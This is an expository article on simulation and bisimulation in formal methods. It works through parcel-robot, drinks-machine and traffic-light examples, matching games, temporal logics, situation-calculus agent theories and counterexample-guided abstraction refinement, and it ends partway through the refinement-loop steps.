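# Simulation and Bisimulation: What Each Guarantees When Comparing the Behaviour of Agents

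## Transition systems, agents and the two relations

Simulation and bisimulation are relations between systems that move from state to state. Computer scientists use them to decide when one description of a program, machine or agent can stand in for another, such as a small model for a large program, or an outline of a robot's behaviour for its full control software. One system simulates another if it can match every move the other makes and keep matching from the states they reach. In a bisimulation, each system can match the other in this way, with the same pairing of states used in both directions. Both relations developed in concurrency theory, the study of programs that run side by side and interact. They later became standard tools in the formal study of autonomous agents and in model checking, where an algorithm checks a model of a system against a formal requirement.

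### Transition systems

A transition system consists of a set of states, a set of labels and a set of moves, where each move leads from one state to another and carries one label. Larsen, Schilling and Srba give this definition in *Simulation Relations and Applications in Formal Methods* and note that such a system is a directed graph with labelled edges. When the system models an agent, the labels are the agent's actions. Model checking also needs the set of facts that are true at each state, which gives the system four components: the states S, the actions Act, the moves →, and a function L that gives each state its facts. The notation s –a→ t stands for a move from s to t by action a.

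A robot that delivers one parcel needs only four states.

| State | Fact | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | at depot | load → Loaded |
| Loaded | on board | unload → Ready; drive → Delivered; drive → Dropped |
| Delivered | delivered | wait → Delivered |
| Dropped | dropped | wait → Dropped |

An action is executable in a state if at least one move with its label leaves that state, so the robot can drive only when the parcel is on board. Driving is nondeterministic because it can lead from the same state to either Delivered or Dropped. The model leaves out whatever decides between them, which might be a loose strap or a pothole. The wait moves don't change the state, but they let every run continue forever, as the usual definitions of the temporal logics require. A run is a sequence of states that the robot can pass through, and a trace is the sequence of actions along the way.

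### Simulation

Let A and B be transition systems with the same actions. A relation R between the states of A and the states of B is a simulation if every pair (s, t) in R meets two conditions:

1. The two states agree on the facts: L(s) = L(t).
2. For every move s –a→ s′ in A there is a move t –a→ t′ in B such that (s′, t′) is also in R.

B simulates A if some simulation pairs each initial state of A with an initial state of B. This means that B can match A, but not necessarily that A can match B.

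Suppose a careful robot never drops the parcel, so it has all the states and moves of the plain robot in the table except the state Dropped and the move into it. Both robots start in Ready. The plain robot simulates the careful one, as shown by the relation that pairs Ready with Ready, Loaded with Loaded and Delivered with Delivered. For example, the careful robot can unload or drive to Delivered from Loaded, and the plain robot can make both moves too. The careful robot does not simulate the plain one, because the plain robot can drive into Dropped and the careful robot has no state where the fact "dropped" holds.

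Simulation does not require the simulated system to do anything. A robot that is switched off at the depot has no moves to match, so the plain robot simulates it. Larsen and colleagues raise this as a drawback when engineers use simulation to compare an implementation with its specification, because any specification simulates an implementation that is stuck from the start.

Although the definition covers only single steps, it implies that if B simulates A, then B has every trace that A has. The converse fails, and the standard counterexample is a drinks machine, which Sangiorgi (2012) uses to motivate the subject in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*. The original machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. A faulty replacement takes a coin and then moves at random into one of two states, one where only the tea button works and one where only the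 coffee button works. The two machines have the same traces, coin then tea and coin then coffee, but a customer who wants tea can get stuck at the replacement. The original simulates the replacement, but the replacement does not simulate the original, because after the coin the original offers both buttons and neither state of the replacement does.

Two systems are in mutual simulation if each simulates the other. The relation used in one direction need not be the converse of the relation used in the other.

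### Bisimulation

A bisimulation is a relation R between the states of A and the states of B such that every pair (s, t) in R meets three conditions:

1. L(s) = L(t).
2. For every move s –a→ s′ in A there is a move t –a→ t′ in B with (s′, t′) in R.
3. For every move t –a→ t′ in B there is a move s –a→ s′ in A with (s′, t′) in R.

A and B are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs every initial state of each with an initial state of the other. Many textbooks define a bisimulation as a symmetric simulation on the states of a single system, which gives the same notion of bisimilar states.

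To prove that two systems are bisimilar, one lists pairs of states and checks each pair. Take a two-shelf robot that collects its parcel from shelf 1 and unloads it onto shelf 2, from which it can load again, but is otherwise identical to the plain robot. The obvious list pairs Ready with shelf 1 and the other states with their namesakes. It fails at (Loaded, Loaded), because when both robots unload they arrive at Ready and shelf 2, a pair that is not on the list. Adding that pair fixes the list, because from Ready and shelf 2 both robots can only load, which leads back to (Loaded, Loaded). The five pairs now form a bisimulation. Sangiorgi works through a similar example and then a variant in which the robot may put the parcel back on either shelf. The original list still fails there, because every move must be matched and unloading onto shelf 2 leads to an unlisted pair. This is easy to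 miss because unloading onto shelf 1 leads to a listed pair. In both versions the two shelves behave alike, and merging them gives back the plain robot. The system that results from merging equivalent states is called the quotient.

The same conditions can be used to show that two agents are not bisimilar. The method starts with all pairs of states that agree on the facts and removes any pair that has an unmatched move. Removing one pair can leave a move in another pair unmatched, so the process repeats until nothing changes. For the careful and the plain robot, the starting list is (Ready, Ready), (Loaded, Loaded) and (Delivered, Delivered). First, (Loaded, Loaded) is removed, because only the plain robot can drop the parcel. Then (Ready, Ready) is removed, because loading leads to a pair that is no longer on the list. Only (Delivered, Delivered) remains, so the robots are not bisimilar.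 *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) explains that the remaining pairs form the largest bisimulation, and that on a finite system the process reaches it after finitely many rounds.

### The matching game

Both relations can also be defined by a game between a challenger and a defender, with one token on a state of A and another on a state of B. To test whether B simulates A, the challenger makes any available move with the token in A in each round, and the defender must make a move with the same label with the token in B. The defender loses if there is no such move, or if the tokens are ever on states with different facts. The defender wins if the challenger cannot move or if the game never ends. B simulates A exactly when the defender has a winning strategy, a way of answering that wins however the challenger plays.

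The bisimulation game differs from the simulation game only in that the challenger may choose, at the start of every round, which of the two tokens to move, and the defender must answer with the other. *Bisimulation as a Fixed Point* (Noll and Thiemann, 2025) gives the matching theorem that two states are bisimilar if and only if the defender can always win from them.

A challenger who may move only the careful robot cannot win, because the defender can copy each move with the plain one. Under the bisimulation rules, the challenger can load with the careful robot and, after the defender loads with the plain robot, switch sides and drive the plain robot into Dropped. The defender can then only drive the careful robot to Delivered, where different facts hold, so the defender loses. Bisimulation is stronger than mutual simulation because the challenger can switch sides during the game, whereas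 in the game for mutual simulation the challenger must pick a side before the first round and keep it.

The number of rounds a challenger needs to win has no upper limit. Amadio shows this with a sequence of pairs of systems, numbered from 0. In pair 0, one system can do only b and the other only c, so the challenger wins in one round. In each later pair, both systems start with action a. After a, one can still choose between the two systems of the previous pair, while the other makes that choice in doing a. Pair 1 is the drinks machine and its replacement, where the challenger needs two rounds. In pair n, the defender loses in round n + 1.

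### Properties and the languages for them

The properties people usually check when verifying an agent fall into three kinds. A universal property concerns all possible runs, such as "no run ever drops the parcel", which is true of the careful robot and false of the plain one. An existential property requires only that a certain kind of run exists, such as "the parcel can be delivered", which is true of both robots. A mixed property combines the two, such as "whatever has happened so far, a delivery is still possible". The careful robot has this property, but the plain robot lacks it because it can reach the state Dropped, which it cannot leave. Simulation and bisimulation differ in which of these kinds they carry over from one system to another.

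Temporal logics express such properties by describing facts that hold at different times. One of them, CTL*, has the quantifiers A ("on every run from here") and E ("on some run from here"). Its operators X ("in the next state"), F ("now or at some later point"), G ("always") and U ("until") describe positions along a run. The mixed property above becomes A G E F delivered. ACTL*, the universal fragment of CTL*, keeps A and drops E. It allows "not" only in front of single facts, because the negation of an A-formula is an E-formula. "The parcel is never dropped on any run" is A G ¬dropped. ECTL*, the existential fragment, keeps E and drops A, with the same restriction on "not". It includes E F delivered and E G F at-depot ("on some run the parcel is back at the depot again and again"). The plain robot satisfies the second formula by loading and unloading forever.

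CTL* formulas refer to facts but not to actions, whereas Hennessy–Milner logic has operators for actions. The formula ⟨a⟩φ means that some a-move leads to a state where φ holds, and [a]φ means that every a-move does. In Ready, the careful robot satisfies ⟨load⟩[drive]delivered, since it can load and will then deliver whenever it drives, but the plain robot does not. The two drinks machines differ on ⟨coin⟩(⟨tea⟩true ∧ ⟨coffee⟩true), which is true only if both buttons can work after the same coin.

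A finite formula of Hennessy–Milner logic reaches only as many steps ahead as it has nested modalities. The mu-calculus, which Dexter Kozen introduced in 1983, removes the limit by letting a formula refer to itself. "The parcel can be delivered" becomes

μx.(delivered ∨ ⟨load⟩x ∨ ⟨unload⟩x ∨ ⟨drive⟩x).

To evaluate the formula, we start with no states and apply it repeatedly. The first pass gives Delivered. The second adds Loaded, from which one drive can reach Delivered, and the third adds Ready. A fourth pass adds nothing, so the formula holds in those three states and fails in Dropped. The symbol μ denotes the smallest solution, while ν denotes the largest and is used for behaviour that never ends. For example, νx.⟨load⟩⟨unload⟩x holds where the robot can keep loading and unloading forever.

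### Where the relations came from

Robin Milner arrived at simulation while trying to verify programs. In 2003 he told Berger, in *Milner Interview*, about a chemist's Fortran program that was hard to prove anything about because it packed its matrices into one big array to save time. In a handwritten 1970 memo, reproduced in decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025), he set out to show how such a program simulates "the ideal program that never got written". The published version, *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (Milner, 1971), already makes mutual simulation an equivalence between programs and treats each class of equivalent programs as an approximation to an algorithm.

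Bisimulation came a decade later, in response to a flaw in Milner's next theory. His 1980 book on communicating processes treated two processes as equivalent if they matched to every finite depth. David Park read the book while on sabbatical in Edinburgh. By Milner's account, Park objected that the definition did not give a maximal fixed point, the largest relation that satisfies its own matching conditions, and later suggested the name "mimicry", but Milner preferred "bisimulation". Park published the idea in 1981.

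An example in Amadio's notes illustrates the objection. On its first trip, one robot commits to some finite number of trips, with no upper bound on that number. A second robot has the same options and can also choose to go on forever. In the matching game, the challenger takes the endless option, the defender has to settle for some number n, and the defender loses once those trips run out. But if the players agree on a number of rounds in advance, the defender can pick a large enough n to survive. The robots therefore match to every finite depth without being bisimilar. Milner's earlier definition and Park's can differ only when an action can have infinitely many outcomes.

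Matthew Hennessy and Milner published their logic in 1980 and a fuller account in 1985. Milner told Berger that finding such a simple logic that captured the equivalence helped convince him the theory was on the right track. Others discovered bisimulation in modal logic and set theory at roughly the same time, as Sangiorgi (2011) describes in *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction*.

### Agents described by a theory

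The parcel robot has few enough states to list, but an agent that handles many parcels, roads and customers has too many, so researchers often describe it with logical axioms. A common language for this is the situation calculus, which John McCarthy introduced in the 1960s. This account follows *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024).

A situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the initial situation, before any action, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. After loading and then delivering parcel 7, the agent is in do(deliver(7), do(load(7), S₀)). A fluent is a fact whose truth can vary between situations, so it takes the situation as its last argument, as in OnBoard(7, s). Because do(a, s) is a single situation, each action has one outcome, and a nondeterministic drive has to be split into two actions, such as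 deliver and drop.

The predicate Poss(a, s) means that action a is executable in s. For every type of action the theory contains a precondition axiom, for instance

Poss(load(p), s) ≡ AtDepot(p, s).

For every fluent it contains a successor state axiom, which lists all the ways in which the fluent can become true or remain true:

OnBoard(p, do(a, s)) ≡ a = load(p) ∨ (OnBoard(p, s) ∧ a ≠ unload(p) ∧ a ≠ deliver(p) ∧ a ≠ drop(p)).

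Because the list is complete, nothing else affects the fluent. Without such axioms, a theory would need a separate statement for every action that leaves a given fact unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem. A basic action theory consists of these axioms, a description of S₀ and some general axioms about names and situations.

Successor state axioms also let us reduce questions about later situations to questions about the initial one, by a procedure called regression. For example, to determine whether parcel 7 is on board after the agent loads parcel 8, regression replaces OnBoard(7, do(load(8), S₀)) with the right-hand side of its axiom. Because loading 8 is not loading, unloading, delivering or dropping 7, the right-hand side simplifies to OnBoard(7, S₀).

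For behaviour that takes more than one action there is Golog, a programming language whose basic steps are the actions of such a theory. Banihashemi and colleagues use its concurrent extension, ConGolog. Programs can test a condition (φ?), run one program after another (δ₁; δ₂), choose between two programs (δ₁ | δ₂), pick an object (πx.δ), repeat (δ*) and interleave two programs. The program

(πp.(AtDepot(p)?; load(p); deliver(p)))*; (¬∃p.AtDepot(p))?

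delivers parcels in any order until the depot is empty. A Golog program therefore gives rise to a transition system of its own, in which a state consists of the current situation and the part of the program still to run. The drinks machines reappear here as a; (b | c) and (a; b) | (a; c). After a, the history determines what is left of a; (b | c), while for (a; b) | (a; c) the rest could be b or c. Banihashemi and colleagues call programs of the kind a; (b | c) situation-determined, and they insist on this property when they use a refinement mapping, a translation of high-level actions into low-level programs and of high-level fluents into low-level formulas.

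The description of S₀ need not be complete. In the logistics example of Banihashemi and colleagues, an agent has to deliver shipment 123, and the high-level theory leaves open whether the shipment has priority. A model of a theory is one complete way the world could be that fits all the axioms, so shipment 123 has priority in some models of this theory and not in others. Each model is a transition system, with situations as states and executable actions as moves. The models here differ in their moves too, because priority shipments may not use one of the routes. Comparing two agent theories therefore means comparing two families of transition systems, and the comparison has to specify which model of one theory goes with which model of the other.

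## Two robots that can imitate each other but are not bisimilar

Two systems can each simulate the other without being bisimilar. For example, suppose robot P takes a parcel from a shelf and can then carry it to the left bay or the right bay. Robot Q has the same options, but its gripper sometimes catches the parcel askew, and then Q can only carry it to the left bay.

| State | Fact | Moves of P | Moves of Q |
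|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | at shelf | pick → Holding | pick → Holding; pick → Blocked |
| Holding | holding | left → Left; right → Right | left → Left; right → Right |
| Blocked | holding | (P has no such state) | left → Left |
| Left | at left bay | wait → Left | wait → Left |
| Right | at right bay | wait → Right | wait → Right |

Both robots start in Shelf. The fact "holding" is true in both Holding and Blocked, so the facts alone cannot be used to tell which of the two states Q's pick-up led to. If the model had a separate fact for a crooked grip, P could not simulate Q, because P has no state where that fact holds.

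Process theorists write ab for "a, then b" and + for a choice. If we leave out the waiting, P is a(b + c) and Q is ab + a(b + c). Van Glabbeek's *The Linear Time* (1990) uses the same pair as a counterexample, and orders eleven notions of process equivalence by how many processes they treat as equivalent.

### Checking the two relations

Pairing each state of P with the state of Q that has the same name shows that Q simulates P. P starts by picking up the parcel, which takes it to Holding, and Q matches this with the pick-up that leads to its own Holding. From there Q can copy a move in either direction, and in the bays both robots only wait. Q never has to enter Blocked, because it can choose which pick-up to use.

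The relation showing that P simulates Q consists of the same pairs reversed, plus (Blocked, Holding). The extra pair is needed because when Q picks up and moves to Blocked, P can only respond by moving to Holding. The pair meets both conditions because the same facts hold in both states and Q's only move from Blocked is to the left, which P can copy. P could also go right from Holding, but a simulation of Q by P only requires P to match Q's moves.

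No bisimulation relates the two robots. Any bisimulation between them would have to pair their Shelf states. Q can pick up into Blocked and P can only answer with Holding, so the bisimulation would also have to pair P's Holding with Q's Blocked. But P can go right from Holding, and Q cannot go right from Blocked. In the matching game, the challenger wins in two rounds by picking up with Q into Blocked, then switching sides and going right with P.

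This win comes from the property "after every pick-up, going right is possible", or [pick]⟨right⟩true in Hennessy–Milner logic. The property holds for P and fails for Q. The plan "pick up, then go right" always succeeds with P, but Q sometimes reaches Blocked and cannot go right. An engineer who checked the plan on P and relied on mutual simulation to conclude that it always works for Q would be wrong.

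The older textbook example compares a drinks machine, a(b + c), with its faulty replacement, ab + ac. The robot version of the replacement is robot C, which after picking up is always able to go only left or only right. P and C have the same traces, but while P simulates C, C does not simulate P.

| Formula | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨pick⟩⟨right⟩true | true | true | true |
| ⟨pick⟩(⟨left⟩true ∧ ⟨right⟩true) | true | true | false |
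| [pick]⟨right⟩true | true | false | false |

Comparing traces alone would treat all three robots as the same. Mutual simulation separates C from the other two, and bisimulation separates all three.

An observer can tell P and Q apart without access to the robot's internal state, using an experiment that van Glabbeek describes. The process sits in a black box with a display that shows the current action and a switch for blocking each action. After the pick-up, the observer blocks everything except "right". P always goes right, but Q sometimes stops and the display goes blank.

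Simulation corresponds to a different experiment, in which the observer cannot block actions but can copy the box in mid-run and watch the copies separately. Neither experiment can replace the other. For example, two robots each pick up a parcel, drive to a junction and turn left or right. The pick-up settles which way the first robot will turn, while the drive settles it for the second. An observer who blocks actions cannot tell these robots apart, but one who copies them after the pick-up can, because only the second robot's copies can turn different ways.

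### Which properties carry over

Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of Hennessy–Milner logic. The proof is by induction on the formula, and only the case ⟨a⟩φ needs an argument. If s satisfies ⟨a⟩φ, some a-move leads from s to a state s′ where φ holds. Any state t bisimilar to s has an a-move to some t′ bisimilar to s′. Since φ is shorter than ⟨a⟩φ, the induction hypothesis applies, and φ holds in t′ too.

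The converse, which Hennessy and Milner also proved, requires every state to have only finitely many successors for each action. Suppose s and t satisfy the same formulas, s has an a-move to s′, and none of the a-successors t₁, …, tₙ of t satisfies the same formulas as s′. Then for each tᵢ there is a formula φᵢ that is true in s′ and false in tᵢ. The formula ⟨a⟩(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) is therefore true in s and false in t, contradicting the assumption. So every move has a match, and the relation "satisfies the same formulas" is itself a bisimulation.

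With infinitely many successors the conjunction would be infinite, and the argument fails. This is why no finite formula separates the two trip-making robots that match to every finite depth. Amadio drops the finiteness assumption by allowing conjunctions of any size. He also uses the game to show why finiteness matters. If a defender can survive any fixed number of rounds and has only finitely many answers to a move, then one of those answers must work for infinitely many lengths of game, and so for all of them.

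Simulation has a matching result for a smaller set of formulas, which use only "and" and ⟨a⟩ and allow negation only in front of single facts. Under the same finiteness assumption, B simulates A exactly when every such formula that is true of A is true of B. A and B therefore simulate each other exactly when they agree on these formulas and on their negations, which use [a] in place of ⟨a⟩. The formula [pick]⟨right⟩true belongs to neither group because it has a ⟨⟩ inside a [].

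For CTL*, the proof extends the matching from single steps to whole runs. If s and t are bisimilar, then for any run from s, t has a move that matches the first step, the state it leads to has a move that matches the next, and so on without end. These moves form a run from t whose state at each position is bisimilar to the corresponding state in the original run and agrees with it on the facts. So if some run from s satisfies a condition, some run from t does too. The same holds from t to s, which proves the case for the quantifier A.

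Browne, Clarke and Grumberg published this theorem in 1988, along with a converse for finite systems: if two states are not bisimilar, a CTL formula is enough to distinguish them. CTL is the part of CTL* in which every X, F, G or U comes directly after A or E. These formulas do not mention actions, so the converse concerns a bisimulation in which a move can be matched by a move with a different label. The theorem assumes that every state has at least one move.

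If B simulates A, every run of A has a counterpart in B. Grumberg and Long (1994) concluded that every ACTL* formula that holds in B also holds in A, since a run of A that violated it would have a counterpart in B that also violated it. By the same argument, ECTL* formulas that hold in A also hold in B. However, a violation in B may have no counterpart in A, in which case it is known in model checking as a spurious counterexample.

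P and Q therefore agree on every ACTL* formula and every ECTL* formula. For example, neither can reach a bay before picking up the parcel, and both can reach the right bay. They disagree on A G (holding → E X at-right-bay), which has an E inside an A.

Bisimilar systems can still differ in some properties. For example, the plain parcel robot in Ready can return to the same state by loading and then unloading, but the two-shelf robot at shelf 1 cannot, because it unloads onto shelf 2, even though the two robots are bisimilar. First-order logic can express this property because its formulas can refer to individual states and compare them. Johan van Benthem proved in 1976 that a first-order formula about a state has the same truth value in all bisimilar states if and only if it is equivalent to a Hennessy–Milner formula.

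The induction above proves the easy half of van Benthem's theorem. The other half concerns a first-order formula φ whose truth value bisimulation leaves unchanged. The proof must show that φ follows from the set of all Hennessy–Milner formulas that φ implies. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, φ then follows from finitely many of them, and their conjunction is a Hennessy–Milner formula equivalent to φ.

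Let t be a state where the whole collection holds. Compactness also provides a state s that satisfies φ and agrees with t on every Hennessy–Milner formula. s and t need not be bisimilar, because they may have infinitely many successors. But both systems have larger versions, with the same first-order properties, in which agreement on all Hennessy–Milner formulas implies bisimilarity. In those versions φ passes from s to t, so it holds in the original t.

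The μ-calculus can express properties that first-order logic cannot, and bisimilar states also satisfy the same μ-calculus formulas. Evaluating a least fixed point adds states in passes, and bisimilar states are added in the same pass.

### Deadlock and systems that stop

The theorems about runs assume that every state has a move. Without that assumption, a robot that always delivers and one that sometimes jams can simulate each other. Suppose the reliable robot picks up a parcel (a) and then delivers it (b), written a.b. The unreliable robot can do the same, but its pick-up may also end in a state Jammed, where it holds the parcel and has no moves, so its behaviour is a.b + a. The unreliable robot can copy everything the reliable one does by never jamming. In the other direction, the reliable robot's Holding state simulates Jammed, because the same facts hold in both states and Jammed has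 no moves to match.

Even a very simple observer can tell the jamming pair apart. In van Glabbeek's version of this example, the display goes blank when the process halts, and only the unreliable robot's display ever goes blank right after the pick-up. The jamming pair is not bisimilar because Holding has a move that Jammed cannot match. P and Q are harder to tell apart, since both always reach a bay if nobody blocks their actions.

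The extreme case is a robot that never leaves the depot. Any robot that starts with the same facts simulates it. This is harmless for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A violation of "the robot never drops the parcel" is a finite run that ends in a drop. If B simulates A, B can match any such run of A, so a proof that B never drops the parcel also covers A, even if A can stop.

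Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, for example that every run eventually delivers the parcel (A F delivered). This property fails if a run goes on forever without delivering or stops too early. The matching argument covers the endless run, because B can follow it forever, but not the early stop. When A stops in Jammed, B is in Holding and can still deliver, so the failure in A has no counterpart in B. A liveness proof for B therefore carries over to A only if A cannot stop.

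Wait moves like those in the tables solve the problem. Once Jammed has one, the reliable robot must match it by waiting while holding the parcel, which it cannot do. It therefore no longer simulates the unreliable robot, so there is no simulation from which to draw the wrong conclusion about delivery. Counting only infinite runs does not help, because A F delivered then holds trivially in a system with no infinite runs.

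### Relations in between

Wait moves solve the problem of jams, but P and Q already have them and still simulate each other. Bisimulation distinguishes P from Q, but it is too strict for many purposes. A specification may allow a robot to go left or right without requiring every robot to be able to do both, whereas a robot bisimilar to the specification must keep both options. Another objection is that, to show by experiment that two robots are not bisimilar, an observer may need to know that a robot has shown every possible outcome of a move. Milner imagined an observer who controls the weather, which determines each choice. Bloom, Istrail and Meyer found this unrealistic, and their work led to a weaker relation, ready simulation.

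A ready simulation is a simulation in which related states also have the same executable actions. This rules out the pair that let P simulate Q, because Blocked allows only "left" while Holding allows "left" and "right". It also rules out pairing Jammed with Holding. In van Glabbeek's experiments, the observer has a lamp for each action, which lights up when that action is available, and an undo button that takes the process back one step.

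Ready simulation requires matched states to offer the same actions, but it does not fully compare where those actions lead. Suppose a robot picks up a parcel and then drives to one of two doors, with the choice of door made during the drive. At one door it can only go left, and at the other only right. A second robot is the same except that its pick-up may also end in a state from which every drive leads to the left-hand door. Each robot ready-simulates the other, because after any pick-up both can only drive. They are not bisimilar, because only the first robot satisfies "after every pick-up, some drive leads to a place where going right is possible".

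The next stricter relation, 2-nested simulation, distinguishes these two robots. *When Are Prime Formulae Characteristic?* (2024) defines it as a simulation in which, whenever t matches s, s also simulates t in the ordinary sense. The robots fail this condition because a state from which every drive leads to the left-hand door does not simulate a state from which the robot can reach either door.

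*A Linear-Time Branching-Time Spectrum for Behavioral Specification Theories* (2016) orders simulation equivalence, bisimilarity and the relations between them by how many times the matching game may switch sides. Allowing no switches gives simulation equivalence, allowing one gives nested simulation equivalence, and allowing any number gives bisimilarity. One switch is enough to separate P from Q.

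Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen took a different approach in 1988, with specifications that have two kinds of moves. A "may" move is one that an implementation is allowed to have, and a "must" move is one that it has to have. Every must move is also a may move. An implementation refines the specification if some relation between their states meets two conditions:

1. For every move of the implementation, the specification has a may move with the same label to a related state.
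2. For every must move of the specification, the implementation has a move with the same label to a related state.

As before, related states agree on the facts. If the specification has no must moves, only the first condition has any effect, and refinement is simulation. If every may move is also a must move, refinement is bisimulation. Most useful specifications lie between these extremes.

P's table can serve as a specification in which every move is a must move except "right", which is a may move. P and Q both refine it, and so does a robot that can go left but never right. A robot that never leaves the shelf does not, because "pick" is a must move. If "right" were also a must move, Q would no longer refine the specification, because Blocked has no "right" move.

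Modal refinement also preserves properties that mix [a] and ⟨a⟩. In a Hennessy–Milner formula evaluated on the specification, [a] ranges over may moves and ⟨a⟩ over must moves. Any formula that holds on the specification in this sense holds in every implementation. With "left" as a must move, [pick]⟨left⟩true therefore holds for all three robots that refine the first specification.

In *The Similarity Control Problem with Required Events* (2026), Wang, Zhu, van Glabbeek and two colleagues attach the requirement to actions instead of individual moves. They study supervisors, which are controllers that run in step with a machine and can disable some of its actions. In their example, a customer who scans an item at a supermarket check-out should be able to bag it or cancel the purchase, but the scanner sometimes ends up in a state where the customer can only bag it. The scanner has the shape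 of Q and its specification the shape of P. Under the usual formulation, the specification only has to simulate the supervised scanner, so a solution exists even though customers still cannot always cancel.

Wang and colleagues therefore mark some actions as required. Their relation is a simulation with an added condition. If the specification can perform a required action, the supervised machine must be able to perform it too and reach a related state. If no actions are required, this is ordinary simulation, and if all are, it is bisimulation except that the specification may have initial states that no initial state of the machine matches. Once cancelling is required, the scanner problem has no solution, because no supervisor can prevent customers from starting and scanning, and those two steps can lead to the state without a cancel option. Someone has to change the scanner itself or give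 up the requirement.

One of their counterexamples has the same structure as the jamming robot. The machine is a.b + a, the specification is a.b, and both actions are required. The supervisor can disable a but not b. A relation that pairs states one at a time and leaves out the jammed state passes all the obvious checks, because a supervisor need not allow every a-move. But the supervisor sees only actions, so it cannot tell a successful a from one that jams, and must either allow both or forbid a altogether. No supervisor works, because forbidding a removes a required action and allowing both lets the machine jam before the required b.

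For this reason the main theorem uses sets of pairs. Each set contains pairs that the supervisor cannot tell apart, so a single reaction must work for all of them. A supervisor exists if and only if some family of such sets covers the starting states, all actions the supervisor cannot disable and all required actions. When the machine and the specification are both deterministic, checking pairs one at a time is enough.

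### Deterministic systems

A system is deterministic if it has one initial state and no state has two moves with the same label. Two deterministic systems that simulate each other are bisimilar. To prove this, let R contain every pair (s, t) in which s and t simulate each other. The initial states form such a pair, and the two states in every pair agree on the facts. We still have to check the moves.

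Suppose s has an a-move to s′. Because t simulates s, t has an a-move to some t′ that simulates s′. Because s simulates t, s has an a-move to some s″ that simulates t′. But s has only one a-move, so s″ is s′. So s′ and t′ simulate each other, and (s′, t′) is in R. The same argument with s and t swapped covers the moves of t, so R is a bisimulation.

The argument that mutual simulation implies bisimilarity requires both systems to be deterministic. P is deterministic but Q is not, and the argument fails at Q's pick-up. When Q moves to Blocked, P matches the move by going to Holding. When P picks up, Q can match by moving to its own Holding instead of Blocked, so Blocked does not have to simulate P's Holding.

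For deterministic systems, even having the same traces is enough for bisimilarity, provided the same facts hold after each trace, because a trace leads to only one state in each system. Park's 1981 paper contains this result for systems without facts. *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) extends it to determinate systems, which are deterministic up to bisimulation. The two-shelf robot that may put its parcel back on either shelf is determinate, because it behaves the same way afterwards whichever shelf it chooses.

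Within a single model of the situation calculus, an agent's behaviour is deterministic at the level of single actions. Two such models that simulate each other from their initial situations are therefore bisimilar. Behaviour is nondeterministic when one high-level action stands for a program that can run in several ways.

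## A traffic light checked through a simplified model

A model checker explores a system's states, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A controller with 40 on/off variables can have about a trillion states. Engineers therefore often check a smaller system that simulates the real one. Simulation in this one direction is enough for universal properties, because every ACTL* formula that holds in the smaller system also holds in the real one.

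*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) describes a procedure that builds the smaller system automatically and corrects it when it is too coarse. One of the paper's examples is a traffic light with three states.

### Merging green and yellow

The light starts at red and goes to green, then to yellow, then back to red. All moves have the same label, and the only fact recorded about each state is whether the light is red. The property to prove is that red always comes again, written A G A F red, and it is true of this light.

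To get a smaller system, we merge green and yellow into one state called "go". Existential abstraction then fixes the rest of the abstract system by three rules:

1. An abstract state is initial if at least one of its concrete states is initial.
2. One abstract state has a move to another if at least one concrete state in the first has a move to a concrete state in the second.
3. An abstract state has the same facts as its concrete states, so we may only merge states that agree on the facts in the property.

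| Move of the light | Move of the abstract system |
|---|---|
| red → green | red → go |
| green → yellow | go → go |
| yellow → red | go → red |

The abstract system simulates the light, because each concrete state can be paired with the abstract state that contains it, and the second rule ensures that every concrete move has a matching abstract move. The light does not simulate the abstract system, because it cannot stay in "go" for three steps. Green and yellow are not bisimilar, since only yellow leads to red, so merging them loses information that a quotient by bisimulation would keep.

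Two states are still enough to prove some properties. For example, "red never lasts two steps", written A G (red → A X ¬red), holds in the abstract system because the only move from red leads to go. Since this is a universal property, it also holds for the light.

### The false alarm

The property "red always comes again" fails in the abstract system, which can move from red to the state "go" and stay there forever. The actual light cannot do this, so the counterexample is spurious.

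A program can detect this by tracking the set of concrete states the light could be in at each step of the counterexample. It starts with the initial states that belong to the first abstract state. At each later step, it takes all successors of the states in the set and keeps those that belong to the next abstract state. If the set becomes empty, no concrete run matches the counterexample.

This works for a finite path, but the counterexample here contains an endless loop. Clarke and colleagues proved that checking a limited number of rounds is enough. Let m be the number of concrete states in the smallest abstract state on the loop. A concrete run that goes round the loop m + 1 times visits that abstract state m + 1 times, so at least two of those visits must be to the same concrete state. The system can repeat the steps between those two visits forever, so the counterexample is genuine.

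For the light, m is 2, because go contains green and yellow. The program therefore follows the path red, go, go, go. The sets are {red}, {green}, {yellow} and the empty set. The last set is empty because yellow leads only to red.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, the 2000 conference paper by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues that preceded the journal article, used only m rounds, without the extra one. With m rounds the path is red, go, go, which the light can follow through green and yellow, so the test would have accepted the false alarm as genuine.

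### Splitting the merged state

After red, green and yellow, the light cannot take another step inside go, so go is the state to split. Yellow is a dead-end state because the light can reach it along the counterexample but cannot continue from there. Green is a bad state because it has the counterexample's next move, but the light cannot be in green at that point. Separating dead-end states from bad states removes the counterexample. Here it splits go into green and yellow, which restores the original model, and the model checker can now prove that red always comes again.

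The original system has only three states, so the abstraction has saved nothing. But suppose the controller also stores the number of waiting cars, from 0 to 999, which can change to any value at each step. The concrete system then has 3,000 states. Merging the red states into one abstract state and all the others into a second gives the same two-state abstraction as before, with the same false alarm. The dead-end states are the 1,000 yellow ones and the bad states are the 1,000 green ones, so separating them produces three abstract states. These are enough for the proof, and the abstract system doesn't need to include the number of cars.

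A merged state can also contain irrelevant states, which are neither dead-end nor bad. Clarke and colleagues give an example with concrete states 1 to 12, merged into four groups of three, and a counterexample that passes through all four groups. In the third group, the system can reach only state 9, which has no move to the fourth group. State 7 has such a move, but the system cannot reach it. State 8 is irrelevant because the system cannot reach it and it has no move to the fourth group.

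### The refinement loop

The whole procedure is known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR:

1. Build a first abstraction by merging all concrete states that agree on every condition in the property and every branching condition in the program.
2. Check the property on the abstract system. If it holds, it also holds in the concrete system, and the procedure stops.
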